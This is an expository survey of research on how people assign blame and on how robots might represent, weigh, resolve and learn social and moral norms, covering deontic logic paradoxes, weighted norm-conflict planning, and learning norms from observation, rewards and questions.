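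In an earlier experiment, people were more likely to name a driver as the primary cause of an accident when he had a worse reason for speeding. Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, gave 174 students a story about John, who was driving home at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone when he hit another car and injured its driver. Half the students read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and half that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. Each story also included another possible cause: spilled oil, a branch covering a stop sign, or the other driver running a stop sign. The students completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was". Of the 87 who read about the cocaine, 69 named John, compared with 43 of the 87 who read about the present. When the other driver had run the stop sign, 17 of 29 named John in the cocaine story and 8 of 29 in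 the present story.

What John had left out at home has no obvious bearing on why two cars collided. Malle and colleagues reply that students may have treated the motive as evidence about the accident, inferring that a man with cocaine to hide would drive faster and pay less attention. The point about speed is weak because both versions of the story gave the same speed. It is more plausible that students inferred he was paying less attention, but nobody can check this because Alicke did not measure what they inferred.

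Malle and colleagues also cite a study by Nadler and McDonnell that used a story in which oxygen tanks in a man's shed exploded and killed a teenager. Compared with a neutral version, people blamed the man more if he kept the oxygen to give illegally to football players, and less if he kept it for his sick daughter. A simple wish to blame would not explain why the good motive reduced blame. This counts against only half of Alicke's theory, though, because it fits the part about immediate approval and disapproval.

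Monroe and Malle's experiments on updating are a stronger challenge to the idea that people want to blame. If they did, they should readily raise their blame after learning something damning and be reluctant to lower it after learning something exculpatory. In four studies, participants adjusted about equally in both directions and ended up assigning about as much blame as people who had received all the information at once. But they were judging strangers in short stories, with nothing at stake, unlike a daughter at her mother's bedside. Malle and colleagues accept that outrage, or a belief that offenders usually escape punishment, can make people more punitive when the evidence is ambiguous. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor go much further in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (2018), arguing that people revise the evidence to support an initial hypothesis of blame.

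Others have doubted that the order is fixed. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, suggests that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other repeatedly as people imagine how events could have gone differently. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, point to victim blaming as a possible exception to standard models. A rape victim has not broken the norm against rape, so under the path model people should not consider blaming her for it. Yet Malle and colleagues cite evidence that people blame a victim more when they focus on what she could have done to prevent the attack. Their model can describe the thought "she could have prevented it", but it does not explain why people think this about her rather than the attacker.

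### Intention and outcome

Cushman instead proposes that people make moral judgements by two processes that can compete. In one, they start with a harmful outcome and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start with an action and consider what the agent believed and wanted. Judgements of wrongness and permissibility depend almost entirely on the second process, while judgements of blame and punishment depend on both.

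One of his tests involved Brown, a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on his rival Smith's salad, wrongly believing that Smith is fatally allergic to them. In one version, Smith is unharmed. In the other, the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, to which Smith really is allergic, and he dies. Two hundred people read each version and chose a prison sentence for Brown. When Smith died, 34.5% gave Brown no prison time, compared with 19.5% when Smith was unharmed. In a second sample of 100 people per version, the figures were 45% and 16%. Among those who gave Brown prison time, Smith's death made no significant difference to the length of the sentence.

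Brown did the same thing in both versions and hurt no one in either. Cushman's explanation is that a death makes people look for its cause. Some of them identify the hazelnuts as the cause, clear Brown of the death and never consider his intention. When nobody dies, there is no cause to look for, so they judge him on his intention.

Malle and colleagues explain a similar result from the welding story by averaging. People blame Jenny for trying to burn her partner but not for a burn that the partner then gets from another piece of metal, so they assign a moderate amount of blame for the combined event. Averaging explains the Brown story less well. If people were averaging, their sentences should have been somewhat shorter in general, but Cushman found that more people gave no sentence and the rest gave sentences of about the same length. His finding rests on one pair of stories, and as published,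 the version with the death says that Brown is the one with the hazelnut allergy. If the participants read that wording, it may have confused some of them.

The two theories also differ over luck. Suppose two nurses make the same careless mistake, and one patient sleeps late while the other dies. On Cushman's account, people will find the mistakes about equally wrong but will blame the nurse whose patient died more. Malle and colleagues think outcomes matter less than this, and that people often treat a terrible outcome as a sign of greater carelessness. They cite a review of earlier studies in which the severity of an outcome correlated with blame at only .17 on average, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. This figure is not directly comparable with Cushman's 22%, because he averaged over people first, which removes much of their disagreement, and because he compared harm with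 no harm.

Harm can also show that someone was mistaken. If Jenny believes that nobody will get hurt and someone burns a hand, people may blame her for not having been more careful. In experiments by Young, Nichols and Saxe, people assigned the same blame for bad and neutral outcomes when the agent's belief was false in both cases. False beliefs could therefore explain the extra blame for accidents, but not the reduced blame for failed attempts, where the person with the false belief is the one who does no harm.

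Cushman's account explains ordinary negligence less well. It implies that people will assign little blame for unintended harm, but not why the nurse who skipped a check deserves more blame than the nurse with the mislabelled vial. To make that distinction, people need to ask whether each nurse had an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so.

### Norms about blaming

Blaming someone can damage their reputation and the relationship, so communities also have norms about blame. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes how communities expect anyone who blames to meet their standards of evidence. The daughter must be able to point to the chart, which other people can also check. Malle and colleagues argue that this makes private judgements more careful, because people who may have to defend their blame have an incentive to keep track of the grounds for it.

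Blame can also be too strong or too weak. According to In-Mind, an online psychology magazine, blame is acceptable only if it is fair, which partly means that it is not too harsh. Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle asked people how acceptable they found 28 ways of responding to a bad deed. Blaming, finding fault and pointing the finger were among the most acceptable, while attacking, slandering and vilifying were the least. But according to Malle and Scheutz, people expect one another to show concern or outrage when somebody breaks a shared norm, and someone who describes a cruel act coldly may seem to have something wrong with them.

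Norms about who may blame whom vary between cultures and periods. A nurse who routinely skips a check has poor standing to criticise a colleague for skipping it, and the colleague may well point this out. These norms are weaker between strangers, who have no relationship to repair and are less likely to have to defend what they say. A norm that requires evidence for blame protects people only if somebody checks the evidence, and powerful groups can even change the norms. Malle and colleagues give the example of Nazi propaganda, which blamed Jews for Germany's economic crisis and justified this by claiming specific, even intentional, acts.

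### What excuses, justifications and apologies change

People usually contest accusations. In one study that Malle and colleagues cite, they at least partly contested 95% of the complaints made to their faces. The path model gives a simple way to sort their answers, because each one disputes a judgement that led to the blame. For example, the nurse could say that the dose was correct, or that a colleague gave it.

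Someone who offers a *justification* admits that the act was intentional and gives an acceptable reason, such as "she was in agony and I couldn't reach a doctor". A worse act needs a better reason. For example, wanting to give someone a little scare may justify a lie, but not an assault.

An *excuse* shows that an agent who did something unintentionally had no obligation to prevent it or was unable to. "I didn't mean to" is therefore only part of an excuse. The daughter would stop asking about the nurse's reasons and ask whether the nurse should and could have prevented the overdose, so blame may remain high. "I didn't know" is also incomplete, because the daughter can reply that the nurse should have known. The nurse would have a stronger excuse if she said that she checked the label and it was wrong. Denying the obligation would be harder, since a nurse who says that doses are not her concern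 rejects the norms of her profession.

An *apology* changes none of these judgements. The nurse who apologises accepts that she broke the norm and deserves the blame, but she changes her relationship with the person she wronged. She acknowledges that the daughter's demand is legitimate and, if she is sincere, commits herself to meeting it in future. Even punishment tends to leave victims dissatisfied if the offender never acknowledges what she did. But an apology also makes a second overdose harder to excuse, because people will expect the nurse to have learned from the first one and taken more care.

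## How can norms be represented so that a machine can reason with them?

Blame starts when someone notices that an event has broken a norm. A robot can notice this, or plan so that nobody has cause to blame it, only if it holds its norms in a form it can compute with. The traditional form is deontic logic, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright developed. It adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that O(A) means that A is obligatory. An action is then forbidden if leaving it undone is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden:

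F(A) = O(¬A)
P(A) = ¬F(A)

On this definition everything obligatory is also permitted, so logicians use "optional" for an action that is neither obligatory nor forbidden.

Logicians usually explain the operators with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An action is obligatory if it happens in every morally acceptable world, forbidden if it happens in none of them, and optional if it happens in some but not others. It follows that whatever an obligatory action entails is also obligatory. For example, a library robot that must reshelve a book must move it, which is useful to infer. But it also follows that the robot must reshelve the book or burn it, since it does one or the other in every world where it reshelves the book. A planner that took this second obligation at face value could satisfy it by burning the book. This problem is called Ross's paradox, and the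 original example was posting a letter or burning it.

### Duties that depend on circumstances

Most norms apply only in some contexts, so a robot needs a way to write "if the context is C, then A is obligatory". The obvious formula, C → O(A), can't help the robot reason about a context before entering it. The arrow is the *material conditional* of elementary logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) point out that such a formula is automatically true wherever C does not hold. While the robot is in the street, both "if I am in a library, I must be quiet" and "if I am in a library, I must sing" are true.

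Roderick Chisholm found a worse problem in 1963. His example has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. The third is a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, one that arises when somebody has neglected another duty. If g means that Jones goes and t means that he tells his neighbours, the natural translation is O(g), O(g → t), ¬g → O(¬t) and ¬g. The first two formulas imply O(t), because in every acceptable world Jones goes, and tells his neighbours if he goes. The other two imply O(¬t). Standard deontic logic assumes that at least one world is acceptable, and Jones cannot both tell and not tell his neighbours in it, so the four formulas contradict each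 other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* notes that the same thing happens in many similar systems.

Writing the two conditionals in the same form does not help, because one of them then follows from another sentence and adds nothing. If the second sentence becomes g → O(t), it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, and so does g → O(¬t). If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from his duty to go, and so does O(¬g → t).

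Robots will often need contrary-to-duty norms. Ribino and Lodato describe a robot that fetches a packet from a post office under three norms: greet people you meet, apologise if you bump into someone, and give up your seat to an elderly person. On the way it bumps into someone and adds an apology to its plan. In a morally perfect world nobody bumps into anyone or apologises for it, so the robot can't work out what to do after a collision by considering only perfect worlds. A 1973 article, *On Chisholm's paradox*, concluded that our duties depend on the best world we can reach from this one. A robot that applies this principle has to work out which worlds it can still reach, which requires planning as well as logic.

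Saint-Croix and Thomason argue that the paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how to formalise a conditional "ought" and how an unconditional one changes with context. An engineer can avoid the contradiction without solving all of these problems.

### A norm as a relation between an action and a context

In 2019 Malle and colleagues proposed replacing C → D(A) with D(A, C), where D stands for any deontic operator. This makes the context part of the norm, so the norm doesn't become true just because the robot is in a different context. The robot then needs a rule for getting from the conditional norm to an actual duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* traces the two halves of the contradiction to two ways of "detaching" an obligation from a conditional. *Factual detachment* requires the condition to be true,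 while *deontic detachment* requires it to be obligatory. Jones's duty to tell his neighbours comes from deontic detachment and his duty not to tell them comes from factual detachment, so a system that allows only one of these avoids the contradiction.

Olson chooses factual detachment, partly because the library and littering experiments suggest that people's norms respond to how a place is, whether or not it ought to be that way. This is a reasonable choice for a robot, but a duty may arise too late to be carried out. If Jones hasn't decided whether to go, he has no duty to phone ahead until it is a fact that he is going. To avoid this problem, a robot would have to count its own intended actions as part of the context.

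Engesser and Ciabattoni show how little logic this approach needs. In their system, a designer writes each conditional norm separately, and the only special rule is factual detachment. A norm can require or forbid only a single action or another norm, never a combination such as "reshelve or burn", so Ross's paradox cannot arise. This restriction comes partly from Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy which held that each command has one goal. The same action can be both obligatory and forbidden without a contradiction. Conditions can also mention beliefs, so a robot could have a duty to warn any reader who does not believe there is a fire. Without beliefs, reasoning in the core logic is no harder in the worst case than reasoning in ordinary propositional logic.

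Exceptions still need separate treatment. A burning library is still a library, so the duty to be quiet applies along with the duty to warn people. The logic can represent both duties without contradiction, but another mechanism has to choose between them.

### Degrees of demand and degrees of certainty

One way to choose between norms is by how strongly people demand each one. Malle and colleagues let D take any value from 0 to 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. Speaking aloud in a library might have a value of 0.15, and burning a book 0.01. They also cite a proposal to put an interval around each value. A robot that has visited one library might estimate the value for speaking aloud as between 0 and 0.4, and narrow the interval later.

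The proposal seems mistaken in equating the width of the interval with the norm's prevalence. A robot could be quite certain that only 60% of readers silence their phones, so the prevalence would be moderate but the uncertainty small. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) avoids this problem by keeping evidence about how people evaluate an action separate from evidence about how common the action is.

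Other systems record how uncertain a norm is but not how strong it is. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) describes a Pepper robot that stores norms by type of scene. Each norm has one of three operators (obligatory, forbidden or permissible) and an interval that expresses the robot's uncertainty about the norm. The robot can be more certain that shouting is forbidden than that arson is forbidden, but it cannot record that arson is worse.

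### The norm network as a data structure

A robot also has to find the relevant norms quickly. Malle and colleagues propose a network of norms that could be stored in a robot. Each node would hold an instruction and its value for demand, and each link would hold a number for how likely the two norms are to be active together. In their early data, 94% of people mentioned the most common norm for a scene and 21% mentioned the eighth most common, so a robot could start with the few norms at the core that nearly everyone shares and work outwards if it has time.

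They also expect each norm to have links to only a few others, so the robot has less to store and search. A thousand norms form 499,500 pairs, but if each norm has links to only ten others, the robot stores only 5,000 links. When "be quiet" becomes active, the robot has to check ten linked norms instead of 999.

The links leave out some relations that a robot needs. Being quiet and warning people of danger could be strongly linked because both apply in libraries, but the number on the link would not show that they can conflict. The links also don't record that whispering is a way of speaking, so a robot needs a separate taxonomy of actions to infer that a ban on speaking covers whispering. The experiments on human memory left open whether people store norms in a network at all, so the best argument for using this network is that it might be efficient.

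### Two ways to activate norms

*Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* introduced two models of how a context activates norms, which Malle and colleagues later described in more detail. In the first, the robot gathers features of its surroundings until one context is clearly the most likely, then activates that context's norms as a set. The features include the place, the time, the type of event, who is present and in what role, and the robot's own role. In the second, each feature activates its own norms without the robot ever deciding what context it is in. For example, bookshelves might activate a norm of silence.

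The models lead to different behavior when a scene mixes features of different contexts. Suppose a library holds a retirement party after closing time, with wine, music and guests chatting between the shelves. A robot that classifies the scene as a library will ask the guests to be quiet. A robot that classifies it as a party will let them talk but may set a tray of red wine on an open atlas, because the norms for parties don't normally cover atlases. A robot that responds to individual features will keep the wine away from the atlas, but it will have to resolve a conflict, because the shelves activate the norm of silence while the music and the guests activate permission to talk.

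A robot that classifies its context first risks loading an entire set of wrong norms, while one that responds to individual features risks activating norms that do not belong together. A designer could add "party in a library" to the list of contexts, but then the list would have no obvious end. The designer could instead require silence only where there are both shelves and people reading, but a norm that depends on enough features at once is effectively a norm for a context.

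Malle and colleagues suggest combining the two models. A few striking features activate some norms, those norms narrow down the likely contexts, and the robot looks for further features that would confirm or rule out its best guess. This could save a lot of searching, since many norms belong to very few contexts. It could also entrench an early mistake if the robot mainly looks for evidence of the context it already suspects. Limiting robots to a few contexts, as Malle and Scheutz proposed in 2015, would help with either model.

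### From norms to plans

Malle and colleagues give each type of active norm a different role in the robot's planning. A prescription creates a goal, and the strength of the demand sets the goal's priority. A permission confirms a goal the robot already has. A prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal if the actions or consequences involved are forbidden.

It would be ideal but impractical for the robot to check every possible plan against every prohibition, because the number of plans grows too fast. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 9,765,625 plans, and comparing them all with 200 prohibitions would take almost two billion checks. A planner that drops a plan at its first forbidden step would need fewer checks, but the number still multiplies with each extra step.

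Malle and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should rely mainly on prescriptions for the current context. There are fewer of these than prohibitions, and they argue that the right ones are safe to pursue. If somebody gives the robot a goal that matches none of them, it can ask for clarification. This approach fits their finding that people think of prescriptions more readily than prohibitions, but it is less safe than they suggest, because a robot can pursue a prescribed goal by forbidden means. A library robot should bring a reader her book, for example, but it could do so by taking the book out of another reader's hands. The robot still has to check its chosen plan against prohibitions, though checking one plan takes much less computation than checking every possible plan.

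### When every plan breaks a norm

Sometimes no plan complies with every norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, point out that in standard deontic logic such a conflict makes everything obligatory, because anything follows from a contradiction. Their method looks for the course of action that breaks the least important norms for the shortest time, rather than trying to deduce what the robot should do.

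They write norms in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at all future times" and U means "until". Each norm also has a weight for its importance. They tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person and has these norms:

| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | G (human(h) → (¬talk U ¬talking(h))) | 5 |
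| Don't get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them come to harm | G (human(x) → ¬injured(x)) | 40,000 |

A program turns each formula into an automaton, a simple device that tracks whether events so far are compatible with the norm. At every time step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and also chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends a norm, the automaton skips that step and the robot pays the norm's weight. Later costs count for slightly less, so that the total stays finite even if a violation never ends:

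cost = sum over steps t of 0.99^t × (weights of the norms suspended at step t)

The robot's surroundings are partly random, because the person wanders between rooms and makes messes. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore model these surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Before acting, the robot calculates a policy that minimises the expected cost. As events unfold, it also revises its account of the past by recalculating which norms to count as suspended for the lowest cost.

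Given only the cleaning norm, the robot cannot fully satisfy it, because the person keeps making messes and the robot's battery runs down. It cleans for as long as it can and then recharges, because a short pause is better than running out of power and never cleaning again. When it finds a puddle that would damage it, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, compared with 200 for vacuuming up the water.

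Broken glass is more serious because it could injure the person, who has a 12.5% chance of changing rooms at each step. Ignoring it for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot accepts the damage and vacuums up the glass, for a penalty of 200. In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person instead, but the person may be on the phone. Interrupting the call has an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor permanently adds 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and leaves the glass.

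These choices seem sensible, but the last one depends on the discount. If the robot multiplied penalties by 0.995 per step instead of 0.99, leaving the floor dirty for ever would carry a penalty of 200. Warning the person would then carry a total penalty of 203.98, and the robot would damage itself to clean up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less. They also assume that all the probabilities are known, and they set the weights by hand.

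The method also becomes too slow as norms accumulate. Four norms give 16 combinations of keeping and suspending at each step, and twenty give more than a million. Engesser and Ciabattoni also minimise the total weight of violated norms, but for a single decision. Under certain conditions, they can efficiently convert the problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem for which good software exists. One condition is, roughly, that the robot's relevant beliefs are true. Otherwise the best decision given its beliefs may differ from the best one given the facts. But their logic has no operators for time, so it does not distinguish a brief violation from a long one unless the designer writes a separate norm for each moment.

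### An illustrative example: a fire in the library

The graded scale and the method of minimising violations can work together. Suppose that a library robot detects a fire five time steps before the alarm will sound. Speaking aloud in the library has a value of 0.15, and warning people of danger has a value of 0.98. All these numbers are invented for illustration. An action with a value of 0.5 is optional, so its weight should be zero, and the weight should grow with distance from that point:

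weight = 2 × |value − 0.5|

The norm against speaking then has a weight of 0.70, and the norm of warning people has a weight of 0.96. If one step of speaking is enough to warn everyone, the penalty for speaking is 0.70. The robot should speak, because staying silent until the alarm sounds would break the warning norm for five steps, with a penalty of 5 × 0.96 = 4.80, or about 4.70 with Kasenberg and Scheutz's discount.

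That is the right answer, but the robot reaches it only if it can deliver the warning quickly. If it has to go from room to room and speak for seven steps, the penalty for speaking is 4.90, which is more than the penalty for silence. The robot would then stay silent, and no librarian would agree with that choice. No weight on this scale can exceed 1, so even the most important norm counts for less than one and a half times as much as the rule against speaking. Kasenberg and Scheutz, by contrast, made preventing injury 8,000 times as important as not interrupting. People's ordering of words such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden" supports a scale of demand, but a designer cannot work out from it how many interruptions are as bad as one injury.

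The scale also ignores how severe the consequences are in a particular case. Malle and colleagues suggest that demand depends partly on this severity, but a norm's value reflects its usual consequences. The duty to warn has a value of 0.98 whether the fire threatens one reader beside the exit or two hundred people upstairs. The calculation also ignores uncertainty, because it uses a single number. If the value for speaking could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.45, its weight could be anywhere between 0.90 and 0.10.

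Larger weights would fix the seven-step case, but any method that adds up violations lets enough small ones outweigh a large one. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention a lexicographic ordering as an alternative, in which no number of lesser violations can outweigh a more important one. The robot would then always warn people of a fire, but it would also interrupt them constantly, since there is nearly always some tiny risk of injury to mention. A designer could avoid this by setting a minimum risk, but would then have to decide how much risk justifies an interruption, which is the trade-off the ordering was supposed to avoid.

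### Norms attached to roles

The norms described so far apply to anyone in the context, but some norms depend on a person's role. For example, a librarian may ask a noisy reader to leave, but another reader usually may not. Roles are central to *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018), which defines an *institution* as a set of roles, actions, artifacts and norms. In football, the roles include goalkeeper and referee, and the artifacts include a ball and two goals. A typical norm is must(goalkeeper, defend, ownGoal). Norms can also specify where or in what order things happen, or how many people may fill a role.

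None of this mentions a particular person, robot or object. A separate *grounding* connects the institution to a real situation. Children starting a game in a meadow might decide that two trees are the goalposts, that Tom is the goalkeeper, and that kicking the ball counts as attacking. Robots at a tournament can use the same institution with a different grounding. A library robot could keep its norms when it moves to a mobile library, where the reading room is the back of a van. Tomic and colleagues also provide methods for planning within an institution and checking whether events complied with its norms, and demonstrate the framework on real robots.

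The separation makes norms reusable, but somebody has to supply the grounding. Deciding that a meadow is now a football pitch is much like recognising a context, but harder because it also requires recognising who has which role. The framework also gives each agent only one role, while a library robot might be both a guide and a fire warden. Its basic definition has no weights, so it can represent "must be quiet" and "must warn people", but not which of them matters more.

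### Olson's formal theory

Olson also leaves out strength, but represents uncertainty in more detail than an interval can. He considers which of three verdicts a population accepts about an action in a context: obligatory, optional or impermissible. Evidence can support one verdict or a set of them. In his example, a visitor to an imaginary society hears from her friend Karli that "you don't have to wear shoes in public". This leaves open whether shoes are optional or forbidden, so it supports those two verdicts as a set. A barista whose boss has just scolded him then shouts at a customer to put on shoes. The visitor treats Karli's statement as 90% reliable and the barista's as 30%. Combining them gives an interval from 0.86 to 0.96 for the claim that people there do not consider shoes obligatory. Olson counts a claim as believed when the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9, so this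 claim, with a midpoint of 0.91, counts as believed.

On the scale from 0 to 1, Karli's remark would cover the interval from 0 to 0.5. But suppose the visitor remembers only that there is a strict rule about shoes, not whether it requires or forbids them. Those two verdicts lie at opposite ends of the scale, so any interval that contains both also contains "optional", which she knows is wrong. Olson can assign support to "required or forbidden" without including "optional". For Olson, 0.9 means that a population very probably holds a norm, possibly a trivial one, whereas for Malle and colleagues it means that people demand the action strongly.

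A separate part of the theory uses a taxonomy of actions to handle conflicting instructions from one person. Obligations extend to more general actions, so someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection. Prohibitions extend to more specific ones, so someone who must not cook vegetables must not cook peppers. These inferences are *defeasible*, meaning that later information can cancel them. If Karli says "do not cook vegetables" and later "you must help me cook vegetables", the robot concludes that it must help her with the vegetables but still must not cook peppers on its own. The later instruction blocks some consequences of the earlier one, so the robot doesn't need to edit the earlier instruction.

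Designers of such systems often resolve conflicts between norms with rules of thumb, such as preferring the more recent or more specific one. Olson proves that in his system, only recency resolves real conflicts. When the more specific norm seems to take precedence, the two norms are in fact compatible. For example, "you must cook on Monday" does not conflict with "helping to cook is optional", because a person can cook without helping anyone. Olson acknowledges that without further limits, the robot might have to check infinitely many possible exceptions. He also says he does not yet know how to combine this part of the theory with the part about populations.

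Relying on recency can make a robot misread instructions. Suppose a librarian tells the robot on Monday to warn everyone aloud if there is a fire, and on Tuesday not to speak in the library. Warning people aloud is speaking, and the ban came later, so under Olson's rules the robot concludes that the ban covers fire warnings there. If she had given the instructions in the opposite order, the warning would have counted as an exception to the ban. Most people would understand her the same way in either order, because they know that a fire matters much more than noise. Olson's norms have no weights to represent that difference.

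## How could a robot learn norms from the people around it?

A robot can't learn norms just by copying what most people do. It has to find out what people demand of one another. Malle and colleagues illustrated this in 2019 with a beach where many people are eating ice cream and many are standing in line to buy it. A robot that had never seen a beach could count both behaviours and find them equally common, but only standing in line is a norm, because nobody would object to a visitor who didn't want ice cream. The researchers divide the evidence for norms into four kinds: what people say the rules are, what people do, how their actions disadvantage them or benefit others, and how people react to one another.

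### What each kind of evidence reveals

Instructions are the most direct evidence of a norm. A sign can show where to queue, and a parent who tells a child that pushing in is "forbidden" also conveys how strong the norm is. "Everybody here is making a donation" tells a newcomer how common a practice is. But people rarely state their norms. Few laws are on public display, and Malle and colleagues think that spoken instructions may be even rarer than signs. Instructions also leave out many details, such as whether someone told to "queue here" may hold a place for a friend.

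A robot can learn what is common by watching people. A newcomer to a cafeteria can see whether people clear their own dishes, and children infer norms from other people's behaviour from the age of two or three. But observation reveals little about prohibitions, because people who obey one usually do nothing that an observer could see. A robot that sees nobody on a beach stealing ice cream or reciting poetry cannot tell from this that only stealing is forbidden.

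Malle and colleagues suggest that uniform behaviour is a sign of a norm. People wait in line in much the same way but eat ice cream in many different ways. Uniformity is a weak clue, however, since people also open umbrellas in much the same way when it rains, though no norm requires it.

The consequences of an action are more informative. People who give up something they want are probably following a norm, as when they wait to be served although they would prefer to be served immediately. An action that benefits others, such as holding a door open, also suggests a norm. If someone takes another person's ice cream, the victim's distress suggests that the thief has broken a prohibition. To use this evidence, a robot must work out what each person wants and what they gave up. Malle and colleagues said in 2019 that no existing algorithm could do this. The evidence can also mislead, since people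 put up with the discomfort of swimming in cold seas without any norm requiring it.

Disapproval is good evidence of a prohibition, and its intensity indicates how strong the prohibition is. Approval is much weaker evidence of a prescription, because people expect ordinary compliance, such as standing in line, and mostly save praise for those who do more than a norm requires. A robot that relied on praise might learn about heroic acts but miss ordinary duties. However, a robot can learn from disapproval only after somebody breaks a norm. Malle and colleagues point out that people express less disapproval in societies where compliance is high, which are the societies where one would most want to train a robot.

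A reaction can also be ambiguous. Suppose a librarian glares at a man who is eating a sandwich and talking on the phone with his feet on a table. An observer can't tell which of these caused the glare. *Reading the Room* (2026), a study of language models, points out that sanctions often don't show which rule someone broke, and reports that such arbitrary rules are especially hard to learn from observation alone.

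In *NormGym*, the benchmark with hidden, arbitrary norms, a newcomer can narrow down what a norm might be by watching others comply, and it learns directly that an act is unacceptable when the community publicly sanctions it. The 50 norms cover matters such as who may have access to something and how to share resources. Observable sanctions back all of them, which makes the benchmark easier in one respect than a real community, where some norms may go unenforced. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and defines normative behaviour by conventional patterns of sanctioning. It conjectures that newcomers adopt a community's norms by watching whom people sanction. On that view, sanctions are the best evidence a learner could have, but Malle and colleagues' definition allows for norms that nobody has had to enforce, and a learner that relied on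 sanctions would miss those.

### Inferring norms from behaviour

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to choose the actions that bring the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works in the other direction. It starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function R that would make this behaviour a good choice:

expected total of R from the observed behaviour ≥ expected total of R from any alternative

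Many functions satisfy this condition, including one that gives zero reward for everything, so the algorithm needs further assumptions to choose between them.

A reward for eating ice cream can't explain why people on the beach queue, since pushing in would be faster, so the algorithm might add a reward for waiting in line. The resulting function predicts people's behaviour well, but it doesn't show that one reward stands for a desire and the other for a demand. A robot that maximised it would copy the desire as well as follow the norm, so it would queue and then buy an ice cream it couldn't eat.

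Malle and colleagues make a similar objection about roles. In a classroom, a robot might see twenty students sit down and raise their hands before speaking, while the teacher walks around and speaks at will. It would infer that the teacher is breaking the norms. A designer could let the rewards depend on each person's role, but then the robot would need to know who has which role.

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) offers a way to separate norms from desires. It hypothesizes that people understand norms as influences shared by everyone in a social context, which act alongside each person's own desires. If some visitors buy ice cream and others buy coffee, but all of them queue, queuing is more likely to be the norm. This works less well when almost everybody has the same desire, such as for ice cream on a very hot day. It also doesn't handle norms that apply only to some people,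 such as raising hands in a classroom, which the teacher doesn't have to do.

### Rewards from stated norms

A robot could also learn directly from rewards, with people's approval and disapproval as the rewards. But it would have to break norms, for example by pushing into queues, to find out that people object, and Malle and colleagues don't want robots to experiment on the public. A simulation is safer, though somebody has to build the community's reactions into it, which may be as hard as programming the norms.

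Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, calculate rewards from norms that a designer has written down, instead of simulating people's reactions. They use the framework of institutions described earlier, with its roles, actions and artifacts. Their simulated robot, Robby, has to get a pack of batteries from a store. Under the norms, a buyer must pick up the right goods, pay at the cash register, and pick up the goods before paying. A separate program checks whether Robby's behaviour so far has fulfilled or violated each norm. Robby receives a reward of 1 when it has fulfilled all the norms, and loses 0.0001 for every step it takes.

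This worked in a store with three items. With thirteen items, Robby failed to learn in almost all of ten trials, because it hardly ever fulfilled all the norms by chance and so received almost no useful feedback. Tomic and colleagues then simplified Robby's perception so that it received details only about things involved in the norms, such as "the goods", instead of about every item. This reduced the input from 162 numbers to 39, and almost all the trials succeeded.

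The simplification also made the learned behaviour reusable. When the researchers changed "the goods" from batteries to a drill, Robby bought the drill without further training. They then transferred the behaviour to Forky, a simulated factory robot. In Forky's task, a box counted as the goods, and leaving it at a disposal hatch counted as paying. In most attempts Forky lifted the box and took it to the hatch. A robot that learned the factory task from scratch achieved nothing significant in four million steps.

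In a harder version, Robby also had to leave through the door after paying, and it received a partial reward for each norm it fulfilled. Partial rewards can teach bad habits, because a robot that does things in the wrong order may still collect most of them. After a violation, Tomic and colleagues therefore either stopped all further rewards or restarted the attempt. Both methods helped Robby learn, and restarting worked slightly better.

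However, Robby learned how to comply with norms its designer supplied, rather than learning norms from people. This is still useful, because a robot given a rule such as "pay before you leave" also has to learn how to find the cash register. But the method requires somebody who already knows the norms and can define precisely what counts as fulfilling or violating each one.

### Asking questions

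The simplest way for a robot to learn a norm is to ask. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, researchers drove a Pepper robot to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens on a university campus. In each room, Pepper filmed its surroundings, guessed the type of room and asked the experimenter for the right answer. It recognised four of the five rooms whose type it had already seen, and correctly judged four of the other five to be new types.

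Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was permitted to do certain things there, picking at random from six actions, such as talking loudly, walking and capturing images. The researchers set the limit at three because they thought more questions would annoy people. Pepper learned, for example, that it could talk loudly only in kitchens and that it must not capture images in bathrooms.

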